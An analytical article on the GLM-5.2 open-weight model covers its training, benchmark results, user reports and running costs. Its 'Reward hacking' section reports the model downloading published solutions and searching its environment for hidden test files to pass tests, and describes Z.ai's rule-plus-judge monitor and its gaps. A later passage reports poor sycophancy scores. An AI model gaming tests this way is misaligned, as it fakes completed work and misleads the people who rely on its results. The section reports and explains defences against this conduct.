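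In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com tried to reproduce the method without the pretrained critic, which isn't public. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems. When the model could use a Python tool, the critic method was 6 percentage points behind GRPO after 100 steps but 1.4 points ahead after 500. Without the tool, GRPO was still 1.7 points ahead at the end.

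This fits Z.ai's reason for switching, since the critic helped when the model had to use tools over several turns. But the gain was small and came late, because the critic had to learn to predict rewards first. Both studies also used much shorter contexts than GLM-5.2's, up to 128,000 tokens in one and 32,000 in the other. So PPO probably helped GLM-5.2, but these results don't show by how much.

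### Merging the experts

If a developer trains one model on reasoning, then coding, then conversation, each stage may damage what the model learned before. Training a separate expert model for each skill avoids this, but the developer then has to combine them. Z.ai says it merged more than ten experts into GLM-5.2 in about two days. Training the experts would have taken additional time.

Z.ai probably used a version of on-policy distillation, the method with which it restored lost skills at the end of GLM-5's training. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answers. For every token, a teacher that is better at that kind of task gives the probability with which it would have written the same thing. The advantage is

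*A*ₜ = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the advantage is −0.69. The student gets feedback on every token instead of a single pass or fail at the end, which may explain why the merger was so quick. This method also doesn't need a group of attempts, so GLM-5 made only one per prompt.

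The two days are evidence of how fast Z.ai could work, but they don't show how much of the experts' skill GLM-5.2 kept after the merger. Measuring that would require comparing GLM-5.2 with each expert on that expert's own tasks.

### Reward hacking

An agent rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass them without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. According to The Decoder, Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 attempted this more often than GLM-5.1 did. The model downloaded published solutions from the internet, searched its environment for hidden test files, and used what it found to produce an answer.

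Longer rollouts may be part of the reason, since they give an agent more chances to come across a shortcut. A more capable agent may also be better at finding one. Rewarding the shortcuts would teach the model to look for answer keys, which wouldn't help a programmer whose project doesn't have one.

Z.ai's defence checks the agent's actions in two stages while the rollout is running. Simple rules first flag suspicious commands, and a separate language model then judges whether the agent meant to bypass the task. The second stage is necessary because the same command can be legitimate in one case and not in another. Downloading a code library may be a normal part of the job, but downloading a finished version of the project the agent is supposed to repair is cheating. Running the rules first saves money because the judge only reviews the flagged commands.

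*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that if the judge decides a command is a shortcut, the system blocks it and sends the agent a dummy reply. The rollout then continues, so the agent can still solve the problem properly and earn its reward. Stopping the rollout could waste hours of computation, and counting it as a failure would also discourage any good work the agent had done before the shortcut. Dropping the rollout from training would remove the tasks that tempt the model to cheat.

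The judge checks only what the rules flag, so catching shortcuts depends heavily on how well Z.ai wrote those rules. A dummy reply stops a shortcut from working but doesn't necessarily penalise the attempt. GLM-5.2 might therefore still try shortcuts in a user's project, where Z.ai's filter isn't there to block them.

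## How well did it do on coding and agent tests?

Z.ai published 19 scores for GLM-5.2 along with its weights. The model scored below Claude Opus 4.8 on nearly every coding test, usually by less than ten points, and beat GPT-5.5 on several. Outside testers generally agreed that it was the best open model of June 2026, but some found it much further behind the closed models than Z.ai's scores suggest.

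### The scores at release

The main results in the model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, are these. All are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Who tested GLM-5.2 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85.0 | 84.0 | Z.ai | Terminus-2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 | Z.ai | OpenHands |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 18.0 | 58.0 | 70.0 | Z.ai | mini-swe-agent |
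| FrontierSWE (dominance) | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 | Proximal | Not given |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 | The test's makers | Not given |
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | Abundant AI | Not given |

Terminal-Bench is a set of hard tasks for agents that work through the command line, and the ranking of the models on it depends on the harness. With Terminus-2, Opus 4.8 scores 85, 4 points ahead of GLM-5.2. In a separate row for each model's "best reported harness", Z.ai lists 82.7 for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code and 78.9 for Opus 4.8, which can't be Opus 4.8's best result because it scored higher with Terminus-2. Z.ai also removed the time limits for GLM-5.2's run in Claude Code and raised the cap on how much it could write at once.

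Z.ai probably took the other models' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard. Its figures for GLM-5.1, GPT-5.5 and two other models match a copy of that leaderboard, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, which gives them margins of error of 2 to 4 points. The leaderboard also uses mini-swe-agent, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Some tables on the web mislabel SWE-bench Pro scores as DeepSWE scores, so they show GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE, when it was 24 points behind.

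### What an agent has to do

In SWE-bench Pro, an agent changes an existing program to meet a list of requirements written by human experts. The changes average 107 lines of code across four files, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Most programmers would recognise that as a substantial but normal edit.

DeepSWE is a newer test, which the company Datacurve launched in late May 2026, about three weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A program checks whether the finished software behaves correctly, however the agent wrote it. The agent attempts each task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. ProPakistani's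 *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) points out that the leading closed models had scored close together on SWE-bench Pro but were far apart on DeepSWE.

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, has much longer tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Agents averaged 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. Prime Intellect helped design one task, in which the agent has to speed up part of an IBM language model. The new version's speed counts only if its results match the original's on hidden inputs. Most agents understood the code but couldn't make all of it faster while keeping the results accurate.

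GLM-5.2's 74.4 on FrontierSWE is a dominance score, which measures how a model does against the others on the leaderboard, so it doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 solved three-quarters of the tasks. CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* lists the scores of 11 models from before GLM-5.2 joined, and they average 50 per cent, as you would expect if dominance is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins.

This explains why scores shift as models are added. Suppose a model wins 83 per cent of its comparisons with ten rivals. If an equally good model is added, the original model wins half of their comparisons, and its score falls to (10 × 83 + 50) / 11 = 80. If a stronger model is then added, which the original beats only one time in ten, its score falls to (10 × 83 + 50 + 10) / 12 = 74, even though its work hasn't changed. Something like this happened to Opus 4.8, which had 83 on the earlier list and 75.1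 in Z.ai's table, and to GPT-5.5, which went from 79 to 72.6. GLM-5.2's score had fallen to 67.5 by 14 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, the model card of its successor.

Absolute scores look much less impressive. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's rewards on 13 FrontierSWE tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness. The model got zero on seven. Adding an outer harness designed for multi-day projects raised two of those zeros to 0.69 and 0.91 in the first round. A model can therefore have a high dominance score while failing most tasks, and a low absolute score may be partly due to the harness. In September, Proximal released a second version of the test, with 34 tasks and up to 20 hours for each. It runs every model in the same harness and ranks them by average score from 0 to 100 (Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*).

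GLM-5.2 had its weakest result among the long tests on SWE-Marathon. It scored half as high as Opus 4.8, even though Z.ai had trained it specifically for long jobs. GLM-5.1 had scored close to zero.

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were about level on PostTrainBench, in which an agent fine-tunes four language models and is scored on how well they then do on seven benchmarks. Published figures differ on which was ahead. At release, Z.ai listed 34.3 for GLM-5.2 and 37.2 for Opus 4.8. Within a week, Mowshowitz had GLM-5.2 slightly ahead, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the same 34.3 for GLM-5.2 but 34.1 for Opus 4.8. The test's makers probably revised the Opus 4.8 score, though neither table gives a reason. The later figure is the better one to use, but a 0.2-point lead doesn't make GLM-5.2 a clear winner, because its own score is 2.6 points lower, at 31.7, in Z.ai's August table.

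### What outside testers found

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of economically useful work. GLM-5.2 scored 51, against 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. The next-best open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, both scored 44, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models on sale than to its open rivals. Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time, scored 60.

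Mowshowitz collected other rankings in his June post. GLM-5.2 was fifth on Vals, a set of tests of professional work, and between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on LiveBench, which mixes several kinds of question. It came tenth on Arena's agent leaderboard, 16th on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 25th on Arena's ranking for ordinary text. These positions look worse than they are, because the lists often include the same closed model several times with different settings. They still show that GLM-5.2 was better as an agent than as a conversational model.

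Rankings like these don't always separate the effect of the model from that of its harness, the software it runs in. Three papers from 2026 do this better by running GLM-5.2 and other models in the same harness.

*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei and two Chinese universities, has 153 tasks that involve adding features or fixing bugs in apps for OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system. The testers install each finished app on a simulated phone and check that it behaves as requested. They ran eight models three times each in a harness called DevEco Code. GLM-5.2 came first, completing 58.4 per cent of tasks on average, ahead of Kimi K3 on 57.3 and GLM-5.1 on 52.3.

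GLM-5.2's first place isn't secure, because it scored between 56.2 and 60.8 over its three runs and Kimi K3 scored between 53.6 and 62.1. Its improvement over GLM-5.1 is more certain, because its worst run beat GLM-5.1's best. GLM-5.2 took about 32 minutes per task, three times as long as Kimi K3. Almost all of its apps compiled, so its failures were usually apps that could run but didn't do what the task required. The study included only Chinese models, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 compares with Opus or GPT.

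Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) did include American models in *Trace2Eval*. They collected 20,000 sessions of people using coding agents in June and July 2026, chose 129 tasks from them, and reconstructed the files each user had started with. Open-ended requests don't have a single right answer, so an AI judge graded the results. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent, code quality for 35 and user experience for 15.

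| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.9 | 85.7 |

GLM-5.2 came fifth in both harnesses, out of nine models in Claude Code and ten in OpenHands, and beat GPT-5.5 in both. Its weakest area was user experience, with scores of about 68. This may be partly because it can't see the pages it builds.

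The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, is also a Z.ai model and may favour work that resembles its own. It agreed with human graders 93 per cent of the time on whether the work was usable, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But it was less reliable on finer differences, and the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was small. The test didn't include Opus 4.8.

Some of GLM-5.2's success in Lambert's trial might have been due to Claude Code, but in these results the model did slightly better in OpenHands. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, its score changed by less than a point between two harnesses, while Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points and overtook it. So GLM-5.2 doesn't seem to need a particular harness, though neither study used the older version of Claude Code that made Opus 4.5 famous.

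### Was it tuned to the tests?

Mowshowitz put GLM-5.2 at around the level of Opus 4.7 on traditional benchmarks, which developers might target. He added, "The less targetable the benchmark, the worse the performance." He thought the model was somewhat "benchmaxxed", or trained to do well on benchmarks, but not excessively. Developers can do this by training a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the popular tests, without copying any answers.

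The best evidence for his reading came two weeks later, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. One of its tests was PortBench, which it had written and never published. In PortBench, a model converts command-line programs from one programming language to another, and hidden tests check the result.

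| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public maths problems) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software problems) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 1 point behind GPT-5.5 in maths, 6 points behind on the public software problems and 36 points behind on PortBench. For the maths tests, CAISI used a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

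In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 38 on DeepSWE. On PortBench, the two models' scores were too close to separate, given margins of error of about 5 points. PortBench is only one test of one kind of programming, but Z.ai had less chance to prepare for it than for the others.

Results on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which came out after GLM-5.2, support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on version 2.1 but only 4.6 on version 3.0, according to Z.ai's own August table. The new version is much harder for all models, and GLM-5.3 fell from 88.2 to 28.3. But GLM-5.2 did far worse than the other models with a score in that table, which all got at least 17.4.

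The table below shows results that support Mowshowitz's reading and results that count against it. All come from tests that were new, unpublished or missing from Z.ai's release table.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | For comparison | Supports his reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | Opus 4.8: 60.7 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | Other listed models: 17.4 or more | Yes |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | Opus 4.8: 41.0 | Yes |
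| Trace2Eval, in Claude Code | 81.0 | GPT-5.5: 78.1 | No |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,266 | Opus 4.8: 1,356 (third place for GLM-5.2) | No |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | Opus 4.8: 25.7; Fable 5: 23.8 | No |

GLM-5.2 outscored every other open model on AA-Briefcase, a test in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Artificial Analysis introduced the test in the same month as the model's release, so Z.ai is very unlikely to have trained for it. GLM-5.2 also had the second-highest score on Vending-Bench 2, where an agent runs a simulated business, which surprised Mowshowitz. In *GLM 5.2*, the developer okuvshynov rated the model slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about level with GPT-5.5 on a homemade coding test based on the specifications of two file formats.

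Difficulty might explain some of the bad results, because models score close together near the top on easy tests, as in maths, and further apart on hard ones. A weaker model will therefore seem to fall behind on hard tests even if nobody has tuned it to the easy ones. But difficulty doesn't explain why GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE and PostTrainBench, which are both very hard.

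GLM-5.2's results may be better explained by how closely each test resembles the model's training. Z.ai trained it on long jobs such as complex debugging and making programs run faster, and many FrontierSWE tasks also involve making programs faster. Every maker of coding agents trains for ordinary programming requests like those in Trace2Eval. Converting whole programs between languages may have been less familiar. On this view, Mowshowitz was right that the headline scores overstate GLM-5.2's ability, but the model can also do well on tests that aren't public. Users could expect results close to the published ones if their work resembles the popular tests, and worse results if it is more unusual.

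### A step or a steady climb?

GLM-5.2 appears to have improved sharply over GLM-5.1 on several of the long or difficult agent tests, and more gradually on more ordinary programming. In the about two months between the two models, the DeepSWE score rose from 18 to 46.2, while the SWE-bench Pro score rose by less than 4 points.

The formula for long tasks shows how a moderate improvement could produce such a jump. If *S* is the success rate, *S* = *p*ᴺ, so log *S* = *N* log *p*. When errors are rare, −log *p* is close to the error rate per step. Dividing the new model's log *S* by the old model's cancels *N* and gives the new error rate as a share of the old one. For DeepSWE, this share is log 0.462 / log 0.18 = 0.45, so the error rate per step fell by about 55 per cent.

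| Test | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Implied fall in errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 1.0 | 13.0 | 56% |
| DeepSWE | 18.0 | 46.2 | 55% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.5 | 81.0 | 54% |
| OpenHarmony Bench | 52.3 | 58.4 | 17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.4 | 62.1 | 11% |

The first three tests differ greatly in difficulty, but the same improvement would explain the gains on all of them. If GLM-5.2 made slightly less than half as many errors per step as before, the score would rise from 1 to 13 per cent on the hardest test and from about 64 to 81 per cent on the easiest. The close agreement is partly luck, because a score of 1 per cent is very imprecise and real agents can repair their errors. Still, the pattern fits Lambert's impression that a routine update had made new uses possible.

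The last two tests don't fit the idea that GLM-5.2 made half as many errors per step at everything, which would have given it about 76 per cent on SWE-bench Pro instead of 62. Some of the tasks it failed may be faulty or need knowledge it lacks, in which case greater reliability wouldn't help. Z.ai's new training may also have mainly improved the kind of work found in the first three tests.

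## Why did Zvi Mowshowitz call it the best open model yet see few uses for it?

In his June post, Mowshowitz called GLM-5.2 a large step up from GLM-5.1 and recommended it for hard problems, but only to people who need an open model. Most people don't need one and can also use closed models, and he thought the best of those were still substantially better. He could therefore rank GLM-5.2 first among open models and still see few uses for it.

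### The awkward spot

Mowshowitz wrote that the model was in an "awkward spot". Other open models could do easy tasks for much less money, and for hard tasks people usually want the best model they can get. That left the tasks in between, but he wondered whether users had any and how they could identify them.

A simple calculation shows why this is a real problem. Count the cost of a task as the price of running the model, plus the chance of failure times what a failure costs the user, mostly in time spent finding and repairing the damage. These figures are made up:

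| Option | Price per task | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap open model | $0.05 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Best closed model | $1.50 | 5% |

Switching from the cheap model to GLM-5.2 costs 45 cents more per task and avoids one failure in every ten tasks, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than 0.45 / 0.10 = $4.50. Switching from GLM-5.2 to the closed model costs another dollar per task and avoids one failure in every 20, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than 1.00 / 0.05 = $20. GLM-5.2 is therefore the best choice when a failure costs between $4.50 and $20, or about 3 to 12 minutes of repair work for a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour.

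The range can also disappear. Suppose GLM-5.2 generates so much reasoning that a task costs $1.20. It is then a better choice than the cheap model only if a failure costs more than $11.50, but the closed model is better once a failure costs more than $6, so GLM-5.2 is never the best choice. The best choice depends on failure rates, which vary by type of work and which few users have measured.

Some early users thought a cheaper model was enough. In a Hacker News discussion the day after the weights came out, himata4113's *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model on Artificial Analysis*, one programmer reported spending $5 on GLM-5.2 in half an hour. The results didn't seem much better than those of DeepSeek V4, which cost about a quarter as much. Another thought DeepSeek V4 Pro was good enough for 95 per cent of coding tasks.

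Mowshowitz's argument assumes that one model does the whole task, but users can divide it. A commenter on Hacker News recommended paying for a Z.ai subscription and OpenAI's $20 plan, with GLM-5.2 writing the code and GPT-5.5 reviewing and debugging it. To the commenter, this seemed only slightly worse than using GPT for everything on the $200 plan. Failures do less damage when a second model reviews the work, so users can shift some tasks from the closed model to GLM-5.2, but also some from GLM-5.2 to even cheaper models.

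If GLM-5.2 learned partly from Claude's outputs, as Mowshowitz believes, it may share Claude's blind spots. A commenter on his post made this point and concluded that GLM-5.2 would be a poor source of second opinions on Claude's work. Claude should be a poor reviewer of GLM-5.2's code for the same reason, which is a reason to have GPT check it instead.

### Agents that have to stay private

Later in June, in his weekly roundup *AI #174*, Mowshowitz suggested a more specific use, "agents you need to run fully locally or privately". He still called the model "expensive for its class" and expected it often wouldn't be the right fit.

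Privacy is a bigger problem with agents than with chatbots. A person using a chatbot decides what to paste into it, but an agent opens files as it works, and the harness sends their contents to whoever runs the model. In the Hacker News discussion, one user said they knew of several European businesses that had been running models with 70 billion parameters on their own machines and were buying hardware for models ten times as large. Some companies won't send trade secrets to OpenAI or Anthropic, and some legally can't. Another user mentioned lawyers, who have to search vast numbers of confidential documents before a trial.

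A sceptic replied that most companies would do better to negotiate a contract with privacy protections. That may be true of ordinary closed models, but according to another participant, Anthropic's agreements not to retain customers' data didn't cover Fable 5, so a company that insisted on those terms couldn't have used the strongest model.

Some users wanted an open model because closed ones limited what they could do. alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, runs an automated research system and complained about Fable 5's restrictions on AI research. In a message that Mowshowitz quotes, it said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tried that could do real research tasks. In its example, the agent fixed setup problems, followed training runs to the end, and compared the speed and stability of two ways to organise reinforcement learning on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

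On 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2's weights came out, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz expected the new model to take first place among open models once its weights were available. GLM-5.2 was no longer the obvious choice for people who just wanted the strongest open model, but it was still easier to run privately, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and needs much more hardware.

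He reached much the same verdict on Kimi K3. He thought it was too expensive to replace the small open models and would usually lose to the best closed ones, but would be a good choice in some places. This limited usefulness therefore seems to have little to do with GLM-5.2 in particular. The strongest open model will tend to have the same problem as long as closed models are better and smaller open models are cheaper.

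### What users reported

Mowshowitz asked for people's reactions after Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on Chinese AI, urged him to pay attention to the model. He didn't get many replies, but some were very enthusiastic.

Much of the praise was for coding and long unattended jobs. Teortaxes called GLM-5.2 the first Chinese agent that could really handle the "/goal" command, which tells an agent to keep working until it meets a stated goal. Teortaxes said it could keep improving a program for hours, and that the same feature had felt less solid in its Chinese rivals. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, thought GLM-5.2 was at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used it all day and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver", as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek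 moment' with cost-effective coding model*. In *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, Alderson also described it as the first to reach the bar, after using it for a couple of weeks.

The most detailed success story in Mowshowitz's post comes from Michał Wadas, who needed custom error pages for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed at the task the day before and confidently blamed causes outside the project. GLM-5.2 completed it in two hours for $7.32. It found Claude's abandoned attempt in the project's history and inferred that the approach, which it had also planned to use, hadn't worked. It then reproduced the fault, reduced it to the smallest example that still failed, and eventually found a conflict between templates.

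This is good debugging, but it isn't a fair comparison with Opus 4.8, because only GLM-5.2 had Claude's failed attempt to learn from. Opus 4.8 might also have succeeded on a second try with the same history.

Other programmers were less happy. A user called typebulb informally tested GLM-5.2 side by side with Opus 4.8 and found that it excelled at puzzle-like problems but struggled with real ones, lacked common sense and didn't follow basic instructions. After counting the extra time, typebulb found it more expensive than Opus. Another user tests models by having them build a JavaScript engine in C, with more than 90,000 tests to pass. GLM-5.2 was the best open model but only 12th overall. It wrote good code but was bad at deciding what to work on next when the context became very long, although Howard had praised its handling of long contexts.

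Whether the goal is clear may matter more in these reports than whether the task is a puzzle or real work, since Wadas's cluster was real. An agent can check whether an error page appears and keep trying until it does. Andy Timm, another of Mowshowitz's respondents, noticed that GLM-5.2 was weaker when he wanted to develop ideas for a new feature with it. That is also programming work, but the agent has to find out what the user wants through conversation.

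People who used the model mainly for conversation or writing were much less impressed. One got a paragraph in which every sentence had the form "not X but Y", and concluded that the model analyzed a work poorly whenever it couldn't quote other reviews. The writer Gwern asked for 20 versions of an idea for a comic and found even the best five mostly garbage. Someone who uses models for roleplay and fiction thought it only slightly better than GLM-5.1 and still mildly preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro. There were exceptions. One user who interviewed the model at length found its personality unusually consistent, and the model came eighth on a test of long creative writing.

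GLM-5.2 also did badly on the You're Absolutely Right test, which measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy could matter in coding as well as conversation, because an agent that accepts a user's wrong diagnosis may spend hours acting on it. According to Mowshowitz, the open model Kimi K3 scored nearly as well as Claude on the same test, so not all open models share this weakness.

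The lack of vision bothered even people who liked the model. The short post *OK, I tried GLM-5.2 and this is a good model* called it probably the first model good enough to replace closed models entirely, except for people who need vision. Results were mixed when the model wrote code for visual output. One user found its first version of a data dashboard better than Opus's. But Willison, who tests models by asking for drawings in code, got an opossum on a scooter that was far worse than GLM-5.1's. On Hacker News, a user who had it design 3D objects through code found that it made fewer coding errors than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its objects were 6 per cent worse and each took about four times as long.

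Because the weights are public, outsiders could add image input themselves, whereas only Anthropic could make such a change to Claude. *GLM 5.2 with vision!*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a version from the company Baseten that accepts images. It uses MoonViT, an existing image reader, which turns each patch of an image into 1,152 numbers. A small connector converts those into the 6,144 numbers GLM-5.2 uses to represent a token. Baseten trained only the connector, which has 49.5 million parameters, and left GLM-5.2's own parameters unchanged. Because those parameters were never trained on images, the model may read them less well than one trained on images from the start.

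Reports like these can't show how often GLM-5.2 succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people give it a job that Opus 4.8 failed at, and it succeeds 50 times. Those 50 people have a reason to post about it, and few of the other 950 do. But the reports can show that something is possible, such as a two-hour repair without much help. They are also more convincing when people with opposite opinions agree, as they did about vision. Gwern, who disliked GLM's comics, made an exception for its coding.

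Users also weren't all testing the same setup. Howard, who recommended Fireworks as the host, called the model super fast. A Hacker News user who ran it at Max effort said it reasoned for over 15 minutes before writing the first file of a small maths library. Another warned that some hosts set models up badly or compress them without saying so, and remembered differences of 20 to 40 per cent between hosts of an earlier Kimi model.

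### Where he and Lambert disagree

On Twitter, Lambert wrote that "the top end of agentic capabilities" was now available in open models. Mowshowitz quoted this in *AI #174* and disagreed, though he thought GLM-5.2 had probably made open models substantially more capable. The tweet is a stronger claim than the one in Lambert's post, where he set the threshold at Opus 4.5 as people had used it around the start of 2026. Anthropic had released three newer Opus models since then. Mowshowitz could reject the tweet and still accept the threshold, and most of the scores he collected put GLM-5.2 at or above Opus 4.5.

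Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree about how general the model's ability is. Lambert called it a general agent, while Mowshowitz expected it to do worse on less common tasks, partly because he thought it had learned from Claude. CAISI's unpublished programming test supports Mowshowitz, and by October Lambert had become more doubtful about open models outside coding. The best evidence for Lambert's original view is AA-Briefcase, an office-work test on which GLM-5.2 came third. According to Towards AI's *TAI #210*, the test's 91 private tasks belong to four projects with nearly 2,000 files, over 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.

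Lambert and Mowshowitz were mostly answering different questions, though. Lambert asked whether an open model had reached a fixed level, so Anthropic's later releases don't change his answer. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone should choose the model, which depends on the alternatives. Someone who was happy with Opus 4.5 in January could probably have done much of the same work with GLM-5.2 in June, but by then Opus 4.8 was also available.

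Whether they would want Opus 4.8 depends on whether their work has become more demanding. One of Mowshowitz's respondents said GLM-5.2 had become useful and reliable enough for real work in companies. Mowshowitz replied that this is bound to happen for more and more tasks if the tasks stay the same, but not if tasks and standards change. If a company wants the same dashboard every month, a model good enough today will still suffice next year. A programmer who gives the agent harder jobs each time it improves will keep wanting the best one. Lambert seems to be that kind of user, so he might well follow Mowshowitz's advice for his own work.

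They also value openness differently. Mowshowitz thought it was hard to find a niche for GLM-5.2 "unless you inherently value openness", which Lambert does. Lambert worried about a future in which one or two companies own models 10 or 100 times better than everyone else's. If a strong open model makes that less likely, or forces closed developers to lower their prices, it also benefits people who never use it, and a task-by-task comparison of models doesn't measure that benefit.

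Their judgements still differed in July. Mowshowitz listed GLM-5.2 among ten events since DeepSeek R1 that people might have treated as another DeepSeek moment, and wrote that none had fundamentally changed the situation. Lambert ranked Z.ai fifth among the world's AI developers because of GLM-5.2, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

### Why silence also counts as evidence

Mowshowitz valued GLM-5.2 more as evidence about the progress of open models than as a tool. Before its release, he had begun to think that open models were further behind than people usually said, and falling further behind. GLM-5.2 reversed much of that change in his thinking, although in his view "it still is not especially close". He argued that each impressive open model should noticeably raise one's estimate of how well open models are keeping up, and each day without one should slightly lower it.

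This follows from Bayes' rule, which says that new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that impressive open models appear at random, on average every two months if their makers are keeping up and every six months if they are falling behind. A release is then three times as likely on any given day if they are keeping up, so it triples the odds. After *t* months of silence, the odds fall by a factor of

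*e*^(−*t*/2) / *e*^(−*t*/6) = *e*^(−*t*/3)

That is about 1 per cent a day. Someone who starts with even odds would fall to a 27 per cent chance of "keeping up" after three months without a release. One impressive release would bring it back to about 52 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show how one release can justify a large change of mind and still leave a person roughly where they were three months earlier.

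Ignoring the silences is a serious mistake, because four releases would then raise the odds to 81 to 1 even if they were a year apart. Mowshowitz thought much of the public reaction to Chinese models worked rather like this. Their makers look one day further behind every day until they release something, then seem to catch up all at once, which is when most people are paying attention.

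## What does it cost to use, hosted or on private machines?

In June 2026, GLM-5.2's output cost less than a fifth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8's. The saving on whole jobs was smaller, between about a half and three-quarters, because much of an agent's cost comes from re-reading its own records. Running GLM-5.2 on private machines usually costs more than renting it from a host, so running it privately mainly suits organisations that can't send their data elsewhere.

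### Prices per token

Hosts charge one price for input, the text a model reads, and a higher one for output, the text it writes, including its reasoning. Input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request is cheaper, because the host can reuse calculations it has kept in a cache. These were the list prices per million tokens in mid-2026:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
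| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | – | $0.87 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.30 | – | $1.20 |

The GLM-5.2 prices come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The prices for the other two open models come from Morph (2026), a company that hosts GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 is expensive for an open model. In December, Artificial Analysis put the median price of large open models at $0.51 for input and $1.84 for output. GLM-5.2 also costs more than GLM-5, which was $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output in February, according to Hugging Face.

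Almost all of the nine hosts that Willison found in June charged the same as Z.ai, although anyone may host the model and compete on price. Morph charged slightly less, at $1.10 and $4.10. A user in himata4113's Hacker News thread found a host that charged $0.50 and $2.20 for a version compressed to 8 bits.

### Why re-reading dominates the bill

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to repair a program. Its first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the session record grows by 2,000. The harness sends the whole record with each request. The last request contains 118,000 tokens, and all 50 together contain 3.45 million. Only 118,000 of those tokens are new, and the rest come from the cache.

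| | Tokens | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | $0.17 | $0.74 |
| Cached input | 3,332,000 | $0.87 | $1.67 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.11 | $0.63 |
| Total (rounded separately) | | $1.14 | $3.03 |

The figure for new input to Opus uses the $6.25 per million tokens that Anthropic charges to cache text, according to Peng, Lin and Lee's *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026).

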